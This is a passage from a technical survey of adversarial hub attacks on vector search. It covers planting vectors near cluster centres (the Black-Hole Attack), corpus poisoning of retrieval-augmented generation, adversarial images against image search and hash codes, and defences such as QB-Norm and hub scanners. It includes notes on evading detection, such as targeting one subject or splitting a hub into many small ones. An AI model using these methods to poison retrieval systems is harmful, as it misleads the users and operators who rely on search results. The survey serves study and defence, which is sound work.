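Attackers can also make such texts by altering an embedding and then generating a text from it. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports that this method is fast and that its texts, though nonsensical, score as more natural under a language model than those from earlier attacks.

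### The Black-Hole Attack

An attacker who can insert vectors directly into the database doesn't need to find a hub text. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost no stored vectors near the centre of a collection of text embeddings. The Black-Hole Attack plants a tight group of vectors in this nearly empty region, each carrying whatever content the attacker chooses.

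In most tests, the number of planted vectors was 1% of the number already in the database. At the centre of the whole database, they took about 30% of the top-ten places. Li and colleagues then used k-means to divide the database into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. They summarise the result as roughly 80% of top-ten places, but their main table shows a wide range. These are the figures for exact search:

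| Collection | Encoder | Top-ten places taken | Queries with a planted vector in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Contriever | 77% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | BGE | 73% | 94% |
| HotpotQA | GTE | 68% | 90% |
| NQ | Contriever | 53% | 73% |
| NQ | BGE | 58% | 80% |
| NQ | GTE | 47% | 70% |
| MSMARCO | Contriever | 55% | 72% |
| MSMARCO | BGE | 30% | 46% |
| MSMARCO | GTE | 31% | 48% |

Planted vectors take 55% of the places in the results on average. The paper's headline figure of 94.4% is the share of HotpotQA queries with at least one planted vector in the top ten with BGE embeddings.

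HotpotQA has 5.2 million passages, according to Zhong and colleagues, so a rate of 1% would be about 52,000 planted vectors. Ben-Tov and Sharif added 100 texts or fewer. At a rate of 0.1%, planted vectors took 41% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA, 17% on NQ and 15% on MSMARCO.

### Four levels of access

To find the centres, the attacker needs some vectors to cluster. Li and colleagues consider four sources:

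| What the attacker can read | What they cluster | Top-ten places taken |
|---|---|---|
| The whole database | All stored vectors | 30–77% |
| Part of the database | The exported part | With a tenth exported: 62% on HotpotQA, 26% on NQ, 19% on MSMARCO |
| Nothing in the database, but they can use the same encoder | Queries from public datasets | Over 30% on 10 of 14 collections |
| A public dataset of ready-made embeddings | The downloaded vectors | 71–76% on three datasets |

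In the third case, the surrogate attack, the attacker encodes other people's queries in place of the real ones. On six of the 14 collections, this worked better than reading the whole database. Planted vectors filled 93% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA, compared with 77% when the attacker read the whole database. On a collection of 138 million documents, they filled 82%, compared with 64%.

This happens because a hub has to be close to the queries, and the embeddings of questions tend to be some distance from those of the documents that answer them. Questions from different datasets are similar enough to substitute for each other. The surrogate attack did poorly on four collections where queries look like the stored texts. In one of them, Quora, both are questions, so true matches are probably very close.

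In the fourth case, the attacker plants vectors in a dataset and re-uploads it for others to use, without needing to run the encoder or access the victim's database.

### Why the centre is empty

A point near the centre is close to all the others, but that doesn't make data more likely to fall there, and very little does. The Gaussian points from the section on natural hubs show why. In 100 dimensions, a typical point is about 10 from the centre. To be within 5 of it, a point would need unusually small values in most of its 100 coordinates at once, and the probability of that is below one in ten trillion.

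Natural hubs are therefore only slightly more central than other points. The hub in the earlier example had an average squared distance of 172 to the other points, compared with 200 for a typical point and 100 for a vector planted exactly at the centre.

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about when the centre beats every stored vector. Let the database hold $n$ vectors from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ. Write $m_1$ for the trace of Σ, which is the total variance, $m_2$ for the trace of Σ², and $L$ for the variance in the widest direction. For a stored vector $x_i$, another stored vector $x_j$ and the centre $c$,

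$$E\|x_i-c\|^2=\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)m_1,\qquad E\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2m_1$$

The centre starts with about half the squared distance, but $x_i$ has $n-1$ chances of an unusually close neighbour. Standard bounds on how far these distances stray from their averages show that the centre is closer to $x_i$ than every other stored vector, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$2\big(m_1-2\sqrt{m_2t_2}\big)>\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\big(m_1+2\sqrt{m_2t_1}+2Lt_1\big)$$

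where $t_1=\log(2/\delta)$ and $t_2=\log(2(n-1)/\delta)$. The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance to the nearest stored vector, and the right side is an upper limit on the squared distance to the centre.

With equal variance in every direction and δ = 0.05, the condition requires about 393 dimensions for 100,000 vectors and 245 for 100 vectors. A small cluster therefore needs fewer dimensions than a whole database, which helps explain why planting vectors in clusters works better. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the centre dominated at 100 dimensions in simulations.

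Real embeddings partly follow this pattern. In databases of up to 100,000 HotpotQA vectors, the centre of a cluster of about 100 was the nearest neighbour of at least 84% of stored vectors by Euclidean distance. The centre of the whole database lost its advantage as the database grew. On older kinds of vectors with 96 to 128 dimensions, the attack took only 11% to 26% of the top-ten places, though these vectors also differ from modern embeddings in other ways.

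The theorem treats the query as a random draw from the same distribution as the documents, but developers train encoders to put a query near a relevant document. Planted vectors did take fewer places in the search results when a query had close matches.

### Cosine, approximate indexes and multiple vectors

Cosine normalisation weakens the attack but does not stop it. For stored vectors of length 1 whose mean has length $r$, the average cosine is $r$ with the mean's direction and about $r^2$ with each other, as the first section showed. A planted vector in the mean's direction therefore has an average lead of

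$$r-r^2=r(1-r)$$

over a random stored vector. This can never exceed 0.25, and Li and colleagues measured 0.23 to 0.24 on three encoders. They extend the argument from a random stored vector to the nearest one with an approximation, so it is less rigorous than the theorem. In their cluster tests, the centre was the nearest neighbour for at least 74% of vectors by cosine.

Normalisation does prevent a stronger attack. If a database ranks by the raw dot product, a vector's scores scale with its length. An attacker with vector access could plant one very long vector that outranks everything else for every query with which it has a positive cosine. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that encoders that use the dot product are more vulnerable even when the attacker has only input access, and the attack texts had unusually long embeddings.

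Approximate indexes make little difference, because they are designed to return the same neighbours as an exact search. On HotpotQA with Contriever, planted vectors took 75% to 81% of the top-ten places with three such indexes, compared with 77% for exact search. Extreme compression lowered their share to around 50% but also made ordinary searches less accurate.

Li and colleagues did not test systems that store many vectors per item. The closest evidence comes from Zhong and colleagues, who could add texts but not write vectors directly. They added 50 texts of 250 tokens each to the NQ collection and tested ColBERT, which stores a vector for every token. At least one of the texts reached the top 20 for 20% of queries, so storing many vectors doesn't rule out hubs. With 50 shorter texts, the rates on five single-vector encoders ranged from 19% to 99%. An attacker who could write all of an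 item's vectors might place each near a different group of query words, which would probably work better than a single text.

### Who can write vectors

Li and colleagues vary what the attacker can read, but in the first three cases they assume that the attacker can write vectors to the database. People who upload documents normally can't choose the vectors, because the operator's encoder computes them. An attacker would need stolen credentials, help from an insider or a badly protected database. Someone with this access could often delete or replace records too. But planted vectors could affect many searches while leaving the original records intact.

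According to the paper's review of database vendors, which mostly concerns read access, Weaviate and Milvus recommend or offer encryption for stored data but leave vectors readable through their normal interfaces, while Qdrant concentrates on access control. The review does not establish how often an outsider can get write access.

Poisoning a public dataset is the most realistic way to plant vectors, because the victim imports them voluntarily. The attack works only if someone chooses the altered copy and uses its vectors instead of encoding the texts again. Li and colleagues do not estimate how many systems do this.

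## Correcting scores and scanning for hubs

An adversarial hub has to come up in many searches, so counting how often each item appears can reveal it. A search engine's operator can lower the scores of items that match queries in general, so that they need a closer match than other items to rank first. The operator can also scan for items that come up suspiciously often and remove them.

Both methods leave the images unchanged, unlike the cleaning that operators can use against illusions. Zhang, Suya and colleagues found that JPEG compression, blurring and similar changes lowered the R@1 of ordinary searches by an average of 14.1%. Hubs optimised to survive these changes still came first in 24.6% of searches on ImageBind. Score corrections, by contrast, usually improve ordinary searches slightly.

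### Local scaling and mutual proximity

In *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*, Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) studied two ways of rescaling distances to correct the one-sided relations between hubs and their neighbours.

Local scaling judges the distance $d(x,y)$ by how close each item's other neighbours are:

$$\mathrm{LS}(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,y)^2}{\sigma_x\,\sigma_y}\right)$$

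Here $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its k-th nearest neighbour. A hub usually has many close neighbours, so its σ is small and its similarity to any particular item falls.

The mutual proximity of $x$ and $y$ is the share of other items that are farther from both $x$ and $y$ than $x$ and $y$ are from each other. Suppose 99% of the catalogue is farther from a song than a hub is, but only 60% is farther from the hub than the song is. Their mutual proximity is then at most 0.60, so another song with a more balanced relation to the first can rank above the hub.

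Hoedt and colleagues tested mutual proximity on a real music recommender in *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The defence cut the attack's success rate from about 44% to between 0.4% and 5.7%, even though the attacks took it into account. The changes to the songs also became easier to hear. This is good evidence that the defence works for that recommender, but the attacker copied natural hubs rather than aiming at the average query.

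Both methods compare every item with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of items. A catalogue of 15,750 songs has 124 million pairs, and a gallery of a billion photographs has about 5 × 10¹⁷.

### Subtracting a penalty from each item

Methods for large galleries compare items with a query bank instead, which is a stored sample of typical queries. Most of them amount to subtracting a fixed penalty from an item's score in every search. They differ in how they calculate it from the item's cosines with the bank, $p_j(1),\dots,p_j(N)$:

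| Method | Penalty for item $j$ |
|---|---|
| Centring | The average of all $N$ cosines |
| Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) | Half the average of the $K$ highest cosines |
| Nearest Neighbor Normalization | α times the average of the $k$ highest cosines |
| Inverted softmax | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i\exp(\beta\,p_j(i))$ |

The inverted softmax is usually written as a fraction, but *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* shows that it is equivalent to this penalty. With a very small β, it ranks items in almost the same way as centring. As β grows, the closest bank queries count for more, until only the closest one matters.

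A penalty can do harm if the bank is unlike the queries that would find the gallery's items. In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues searched a video collection with banks from three sources. Without any correction, the right video came first for 14.9% of queries:

| Source of the bank | Inverted softmax | CSLS | Querybank Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
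| The same collection (MSR-VTT) | 17.1% | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| Similar video descriptions (MSVD) | 16.4% | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Audio descriptions of films (LSMDC) | 11.6% | 13.4% | 14.9% |

The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the gallery, so they could not show which other videos were hubs. Querybank Normalisation (QB-Norm) avoids the damage by leaving some searches uncorrected.

### Querybank Normalisation on three queries

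QB-Norm first finds the activation set $A$, the items that rank first for at least one query in the bank. If $s_q(j)$ is the cosine between query $q$ and item $j$, the corrected score is

$$\eta_q(j)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\exp(\beta\,s_q(j))}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(\beta\,p_j(i))} & \text{if the top item for } q \text{ is in } A\\[2ex] s_q(j) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

QB-Norm corrects scores in a search only if the item with the highest cosine is a suspected hub, and then it corrects every item's score. Bogolin and colleagues set β to 20.

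Take three photographs and three queries, and let the same queries serve as the bank. The pizza photograph is a hub. Each cell gives the cosine and then the corrected score:

| Query | Photograph of a dog | Photograph of a church | Photograph of a pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 0.30 → 0.96 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.34 → 0.24 |
| "a church" | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.24 |
| "a pizza" | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.38 → 0.53 |

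The pizza ranks first by cosine in all three searches, so it is the only item in $A$ and every search gets the correction. For the dog photograph, the denominator is e⁶ + e² + e² ≈ 418, and its score for "a dog" is e⁶/418 ≈ 0.96. For the pizza, the denominator is e^6.8 + e^6.8 + e^7.6 ≈ 3,794, so its score for "a dog" is only 898/3,794 ≈ 0.24. The right photograph now ranks first for every query, including the one about pizza.

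In practice the bank comes from training data, and a few thousand queries gave good results. On MSCOCO, QB-Norm lowered the skewness of the k-occurrences from 0.56 to 0.16.

### Two banks, balancing and training

*Balance Act* (Wang, Jian and Xue, 2023) adds a second bank, made of items like those in the gallery. It computes an inverted softmax with each bank and multiplies the two. With the video search model CE+, R@1 was 12.6% without correction, 13.3% with the query bank and 14.9% with both banks.

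Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They state as a theorem that an image closer to the mean of the images is also closer on average to the texts. But an image's average squared distance to the texts depends on its distance to the mean of the texts. If the images and texts lie on a line with means of 0 and 10, an image at −1 is closer to the image mean than one at 2 but farther on average from the texts.

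Sinkhorn balancing starts from a table of match scores between every query and every item. It rescales the columns so that each item has the same total, then the rows so that each query does, and repeats until both conditions hold. The inverted softmax balances only the items. In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues report that balancing both sides works better when all the test queries are available at once. A real search engine has to use a query bank instead, and Sinkhorn balancing degrades more than the inverted softmax when that bank differs greatly from the gallery. Their final method adds a bank of gallery-type items to reduce that difference.

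Developers can also reduce hubness during training, so that searches need no bank. An earlier method, HAL, gave hubs more weight in the loss without distinguishing good hubs from bad. Lin and colleagues subtract an item's average cosine similarity to items in the other modality before deciding how strongly to pull it towards a query. This favours relevant neighbours over items that are merely central. Their loss also includes a term that pushes all items towards equal chances of retrieval, which helps items that are rarely retrieved.

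These training methods target natural hubs. To stop an attacker who has the finished encoder, training would also have to make queries less clustered or true matches stronger.

### Corrections against adversarial hubs

Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested QB-Norm on ImageBind with MSCOCO photographs. They recomputed the correction after adding each hub:

| Hub and queries | First, no correction | First, QB-Norm | Top ten, no correction | Top ten, QB-Norm |
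|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal hub, all queries | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Word hub, targeted queries | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| Cluster hub, targeted queries | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 99.0% |

With the universal hub in the gallery, the right photograph ranked first for 10.9% of queries without QB-Norm and 49.7% with it. The hub's median rank fell from 1st to 700th.

After the correction, the hub never ranks first but still reaches the top five for 11.5% of queries, probably because QB-Norm corrects a search only when the photograph with the highest cosine is in the activation set. When the hub has the highest cosine, QB-Norm corrects the scores and the hub drops. When a photograph outside the activation set has the highest cosine, the scores don't change and the hub keeps its second or third place. This is consistent with the results before the correction, when the hub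 was in the top five without being first for 13.0% of queries.

Hubs for one subject mostly escape correction because the bank has few queries on that subject. Suppose a bank holds 5,000 queries, and an unrelated photograph has a cosine of 0.01 with each. A universal hub with a cosine of 0.39 to all of them gets a penalty 0.38 larger than the photograph's, which cancels its advantage. A hub with a cosine of 0.45 to the five bank queries on its subject and 0.01 to the rest gets an extra penalty of only 0.10. Its score on that subject is effectively 0.35, so it still ranks above a true match with a cosine of 0.31. If a tenth of the bank concerned the subject, the extra penalty would be 0.32 and the hub would rank below the true match. A hub that is not the top result for any bank query is also left out of the activation set, so a search that ranks it first gets no correction.

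QB-Norm may even help an attacker who wants to stay hidden. With it, the average cluster hub ranked first for 0.1% of unrelated queries (about 25 searches), down from 8.6%.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues made all these hubs without considering QB-Norm, so their results are a lower limit on what an attacker who knows about the defence could achieve. Such an attacker would have an obvious reason to target a single subject.

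### Cost and the gap between updates

A large search engine might need a bank of millions or billions of queries, and it has to compare each gallery item with that bank. Zhang, Suya and colleagues distinguish a diligent operator, who updates the correction after every new upload, from a lazy one, who updates it periodically. If the operator is lazy, a new hub stays outside the activation set and can top searches until the next update.

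They call the thorough version computationally prohibitive. That may be too pessimistic for a single upload, which only has to be compared once with each query in the bank. This takes about as much work as one exact search through a gallery of the same size. The total work becomes a problem when a site receives millions of uploads a day or often replaces its bank.

*Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (Chowdhury, Wang et al., 2024) reduces the computation by using only the bank queries closest to each item. An approximate index can find these queries more than 100 times faster than an exhaustive comparison. The operator stores the penalty $b$ as an extra coordinate of the item's vector and adds a coordinate of −1 to the query, so the ordinary dot product becomes $q\cdot r-b$. With CLIP on MSCOCO, the method raised R@1 from 30.4% to 37.5% and cut the largest natural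 hub from 162 captions to 48.

It was less reliable than QB-Norm against the universal hub, which still ranked first for 3.3% of queries and in the top ten for 45.2%. A universal hub differs from ordinary photographs mainly in matching thousands of queries, and a penalty based on only the closest few queries reflects little of that difference.

### Defences against planted vectors

Li and colleagues tested three ways of reducing hubness against the Black-Hole Attack, which plants vectors near the centres of clusters in a database. Z-score normalisation standardises the numbers in each embedding. The second method centres the embeddings and rescales them to length 1. The third, noHub, computes new embeddings that spread more evenly over a sphere. The table gives the share of top-ten places that planted vectors took, with recall in brackets. Recall here seems to mean the share of the normal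 top ten that the search still returned:

| Method | HotpotQA | MSMARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 55% | 53% |
| Z-score normalisation | 83% (86%) | 65% (90%) | 69% (87%) |
| Centring and rescaling | 2% (59%) | 12% (77%) | 10% (67%) |
| noHub | 1% (5%) | 14% (11%) | 47% (10%) |

Z-score normalisation made the attack slightly worse. Centring worked best, but it replaced between a quarter and two fifths of the normal results, which few operators would accept permanently.

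Counting was more precise. Li and colleagues divided the database into clusters and used 0.1% of the vectors in each as test queries. They counted how often each stored vector came up, took the median of the counts above zero, and removed every vector with more than twice that median. Recall stayed at about 95%, and with an approximate index the test searches took between 1 and 17 seconds. The results depended on how the attacker had chosen the centres:

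| Collection | Centres of exported vectors, before → after | Centres of surrogate queries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MSMARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| NQ | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The scan used stored documents as test queries, which retrieve vectors planted among documents but rarely those planted among questions. An operator with a log of real searches could use those as test queries and would probably find many of the vectors the scan misses, but Li and colleagues do not report trying this.

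Filters built for retrieval-augmented generation had the same weakness. SeCon-RAG, which flags vectors too close to a cluster's centre, caught 98.3% of planted vectors in the first case and 13.5% in the second. TrustRAG splits each query's top ten results into two groups and discards the denser one. It caught 73.7% and 58.3% in the same two cases, but planted vectors had taken so many of the ten places that only one to three clean documents remained.

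Recomputing all the embeddings with a new encoder removes planted vectors completely, though Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often. A check that needs less computation seems possible for imported data. An operator who has the encoder could encode each imported text once and compare the result with the vector supplied. A planted vector normally won't match its text, because the attacker chooses the vector first and attaches the text afterwards. This check would not catch a hub text or an altered image, because the encoder does produce their vectors.

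### The Adversarial Hubness Detector

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner from researchers at Cisco and elsewhere. The scanner runs thousands of test queries against a database and combines several scores for each item.

The main score measures how often an item comes up, with more weight for high ranks and close matches. The scanner subtracts the median from this rate and divides the result by the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. With the mean and standard deviation, a hub could go undetected because its own count inflates both. Among counts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, for example, the 40 is only two standard deviations above the mean of 10. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so its robust score is 37.

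The cluster-spread test groups the queries by subject and computes how evenly an item's appearances are distributed:

$$\text{spread}=\frac{-\sum_{c=1}^{n}p_c\log p_c}{\log n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the item's appearances that come from group $c$. The result is 0 if all the appearances come from one subject and 1 if they come equally from every subject. Universal hubs scored 0.92, and hubs for one subject scored 0.06.

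The stability test adds random noise to the queries and checks whether an item still appears in the results. Habler and colleagues treat stability as a sign of a hub, because central items drop out of few results when queries shift a little. They also say the test detected a cruder type of hub that lost up to 68% of its appearances under noise. These claims conflict, because such a hub would have a low stability score by their definition.

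Each of two image collections of about 5,000 items contained ten planted universal hubs. The scanner's ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs, and its top 20 included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, its top five were the five planted hubs.

Finding hubs that target a single subject required a separate scan. In a test with ten such hubs and 15 harmless universal hubs, the harmless ones filled the scanner's top ten. When Habler and colleagues used only queries on the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten subject-specific hubs. An operator who doesn't know which subject an attacker has chosen would have to repeat this scan for each subject.

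In a scan of a million real web passages from MS MARCO, which gave a rough measure of false alarms, only one passage in a thousand scored above 5 and none reached 10. Planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17, but in much smaller collections, so they might not score as high among a million passages. The main score separated hubs from clean items perfectly when hubs made up at most 2% of a collection, but it became less accurate at higher shares because the hubs changed what looked normal.

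The attackers in these tests knew the encoder, could sample queries and could write to the database, but knew nothing about the scanner. They optimised vectors directly instead of producing images within a perturbation budget, so their hubs may have been more extreme than those made from uploaded images. Habler and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the scanner might evade it, and that it might also miss hubs that appear in only a few searches. An attacker could replace one large hub with many small ones.

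They plan to score items as they enter the database, which would shorten the time a new hub is active. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that checks at that stage are fundamentally limited against coordinated poisoning, so an operator would still need to repeat the scan later.

### Which attacker each defence stops

The easiest attacker to stop is one who uploads a single universal hub. The hardest uploader to stop is one who targets a narrow subject, unless the operator scans that subject separately:

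| Attacker | Score correction | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a universal hub | QB-Norm keeps it out of first place | Finds nearly all such hubs |
| Uploads a hub for one subject | QB-Norm barely helps | Finds it when the test queries concern that subject |
| Plants vectors at the centres of exported data | Centring works but damages ordinary search | Removes most of their effect |
| Plants vectors at the centres of surrogate queries | No separate result | Largely fails when stored documents serve as test queries |
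| Adapts the attack to the defence | Mutual proximity held up on one music recommender | Not tested |

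## Attacks on image search and binary hash codes

In ordinary image search, both the query and the stored items are photographs. Shoppers use it to find a product from a picture, and photo libraries use it to find other pictures of the same place. Universal hubs rarely rank first in such searches, as the bird photographs showed, but targeting a single query or product is easier. Research on attacks against image search predates the work on joint embedding spaces and covers more goals than making an item turn up for every query.

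### Altering the query or the stored item

In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) sort attacks by which image the attacker alters and whether the aim is to raise or lower an item's rank. Their examples come from a shopping site:

| | Raise an item's rank | Lower an item's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the stored item | A seller alters a photograph of their own product | A seller alters a photograph of a rival's product |
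| Alter the query | An advertising company intercepts a shopper's picture and alters it to favour a client | The same company alters it to hurt a client's competitor |

An adversarial hub belongs in the top left cell. Attacks of this kind are the easiest to carry out because sellers upload their own photographs. Lowering a rival's rank requires access to the rival's listing. Unlike an altered query, which affects only one search, an altered stored item affects every later search.

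### Why attacks on classifiers do poorly on search

In *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) looked for a single pattern of changes that would spoil a search when added to almost any query photograph. They give four reasons why methods for attacking classifiers do not carry over:

- Retrieval datasets usually record which images are similar, without sorting them into classes.
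- Users look at a list, so changing only the first result achieves little.
- Search systems accept images of many sizes, and resizing can destroy a pattern made for one size.
- The system returns an order instead of probabilities, which gives an outsider little help in estimating a gradient.

They compared three losses. The label loss treated clusters of similar images as classes and attacked a classifier trained on them. The pair loss tried to put each altered query closer to images from a distant cluster than to images from its own. The list loss tried to reverse the whole ranking, with more weight on the swaps that would change the NDCG score most. The table shows the average relative fall in retrieval scores on photographs of Oxford and Paris landmarks, for networks that share one method of pooling (the step that condenses an image's features into a single vector):

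| Network | Label loss | Pair loss | List loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 54% | 57% |
| VGG-16 | 58% | 63% | 64% |
| ResNet-101 | 24% | 67% | 68% |

Losses based on order did better than the label loss on every network, though the difference was small on VGG-16. Most of the improvement came from comparing pairs, and reversing the whole list added only one to four percentage points across the six models.

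On AlexNet, a pattern trained on images of one fixed size lowered scores by 17%, while one trained on randomly resized images lowered them by 57%. Patterns transferred better between models with the same architecture but different pooling, where scores fell by 35% to 68%, than between architectures, where they fell by 8% to 24%.

Li and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Images with 100 landmark photographs, and on average 63% of the original results disappeared. They report no comparison with harmless changes such as random noise, so it is unclear how much of the loss the pattern caused.

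### A query that borrows another picture's results

The universal pattern only makes search results worse. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) made a query return the results of a different picture. Their purpose was privacy: a user could search with a picture of a flower and get the results for a private photograph without uploading it. They started from the flower $x_c$ and minimised

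$$1-\cos\big(f(x),f(x_t)\big)+\lambda\|x-x_c\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is the private photograph. Instead of a fixed perturbation budget, λ sets the penalty for departing from the flower. Even with λ = 0, the search usually stopped at an image that still looked like the flower, because it started there and found a match nearby.

Success was measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant images rank above irrelevant ones. When the attacker had full knowledge of an AlexNet system, the private photographs and the disguised queries both scored 41.3 on a collection of Paris landmarks.

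A wrong guess about the pooling method lowered the score by up to 4.4 points. Matching the distribution of each feature's values, regardless of where in the image they occurred, reduced the drop to at most 0.8 points. Matching every feature at every position worked about as well but failed to protect the private picture, because its content could be reconstructed from the network's response to the disguised one.

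The attack failed almost completely on a network it had not been optimised on. Tolias and colleagues optimised queries on AlexNet and ResNet-18 together, then tested them on VGG-16. The mAP fell by 35 to 73 points on four collections, leaving scores between 3 and 13, so two surrogates were evidently too few for the attack to transfer to VGG-16.

### Turning an order into a loss

To move one chosen item up or down, the attacker would ideally optimise its rank. But a rank changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a sum of comparisons. To raise the rank of an altered item $\tilde c$ for a set of queries $Q$ in a gallery $X$, the attacker minimises

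$$\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{x\in X}\max\big(0,\;d(q,\tilde c)-d(q,x)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two embeddings. Suppose the item is 0.9 from a query and three other items are at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. The loss is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5, and it reaches zero when the item ranks first. Reversing the two distances gives the loss for lowering an item's rank.

Each query contributes to the gradient in proportion to the number of gallery items still ranked ahead of the one being optimized. A query that already ranks this item first contributes nothing. The average used to make adversarial hubs lacks this property, but the ranking loss also requires the attacker to know the gallery or have a good sample of it.

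The hardest test used 120,000 eBay photographs of 23,000 products. Ranks are percentages of the whole list, with 0% at the top. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the attack raised a random item's average rank for one query from 50% to 0.0%. It lowered items that started near the top from 1.9% to 99.7%. Raising an item for ten random queries at once was harder, and its average rank reached 2.6%.

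These percentages can overstate how useful the attack is. In a gallery of 60,000 photographs, a rank of 0.1% is 60th place, and few shoppers would scroll that far.

Altering the query can also alert the shopper, who will notice if a photograph of a lamp starts to return shelves and toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the five most relevant other products near the top. With this restriction and the same budget, they could still raise a random product's rank from 50% to 4.8%, or lower a top product's rank from 0.5% to 54.9%.

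### Training a ranking model to resist

All these attacks have to move an embedding, so in their first defence Zhou and colleagues trained the model on images altered to push their embeddings as far as possible from the originals. This training lowered R@1 on the eBay photographs from 63.1% to 46.4% and gave only weak protection. With a budget of 0.01, attackers could still raise a random item to 7.5% of the way down the ranking and lower a top item to 66.4%.

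A year later, in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced part of the problem to the altered images, which could end up near any class, so the training step sometimes moved an embedding the wrong way. Their new method takes a query, a matching image and a non-matching image. It alters the last two until their embeddings are as close together as possible, then trains the model to separate them.

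The table compares the defences on the eBay photographs with a budget of 8/255. The overall score averages ten measures of resistance, each from 0 to 100:

| | No defence | First defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 on unaltered queries | 62.9% | 46.0% | 47.5% |
| Random item after attack to raise it (50% before) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 24.1% |
| Top item after attack to lower it (near 0% before) | 99.3% | 43.6% | 10.5% |
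| R@1 when an attack moves the query as far as possible | 0.0% | 9.6% | 21.2% |
| Overall score | 4.0 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

The new defence makes it much harder to push a product down the search rankings, but it reduces the model's ordinary accuracy by about a quarter. On bird photographs, R@1 fell by about half, from 53.9% to 27.5%. The attacks in these tests ran for only 32 rounds, so longer attacks might do better.

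### Hash codes and the missing gradient

Large image collections often use hash codes to save space and time. A neural network produces K numbers for each image, and the system keeps only their signs:

$$b=\mathrm{sign}(f(x)),\qquad b\in\{-1,1\}^K$$

A 64-bit code takes 8 bytes, while an embedding of 1,024 numbers at 4 bytes each takes 4,096. The system ranks items by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two codes differ. Matching positions add 1 to the dot product and differing positions subtract 1, so

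$$D_H(b,b')=\tfrac12\,(K-b\cdot b')$$

Every code has length √K, so the cosine between two codes is $1-2D_H/K$. Ranking by Hamming distance is therefore the same as ranking by cosine, and the geometry of averages from the first section also applies.

The sign function, like JPEG's rounding, gives attackers a gradient of zero, because a small change to a pixel usually flips no bits. Attackers replace it with the smooth function $\tanh(\alpha z)$, which also runs from −1 to 1. A small α gives a larger slope when the network's output is far from zero. If the output for one bit is 3, the slope is about 0.01 with α = 1 and about 0.09 with α = 0.1. The attack can therefore start with a small α and gradually raise it to bring $\tanh(\alpha z)$ closer to the sign function.

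*Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (Yang et al., 2018) introduced HAG, the first attack on deep hashing. HAG moves the query's hash code as far as possible from the original. In a comparison in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval* (Bai, Chen et al., 2020), HAG cut mAP on ImageNet from 51–70, depending on the code length, to 2–5.

### Letting the target images vote

Bai and colleagues designed DHTA, an attack that alters a query so that it returns images of a class the attacker chooses. DHTA collects the codes of several images from that class and takes a majority vote on each bit to produce a target code. Copying the code of one random image would be simpler, but that image may be unusual.

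Suppose three pictures of cats have these codes:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second cat | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Third cat | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The majority code differs from the three codes by 0, 1 and 1 bits, an average of 2/3. No other code has a lower average, because each bit adds to the total distance separately. For instance, changing bit 2 to −1 would replace one disagreement with two and raise the average to 1.

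The vote gives a centroid for binary codes. The mean $m$ of the three codes is (1, 1/3, −1, 1/3), and the vote takes the sign of each entry. A code's average dot product with the three codes equals its dot product with $m$, which is largest when every sign matches that of $m$. An adversarial hub follows the same principle, except that its target can point in any direction.

In the main tests, nine images voted, and the attacker changed each query by up to 0.032 (about 8/255) over 2,000 rounds. The table gives mAP on ImageNet, with the attacker's class as the right answer in the first three rows:

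| Query | 16 bits | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Altered to match one target image | 44.4 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 65.6 |
| Altered to match the vote | 63.7 | 77.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
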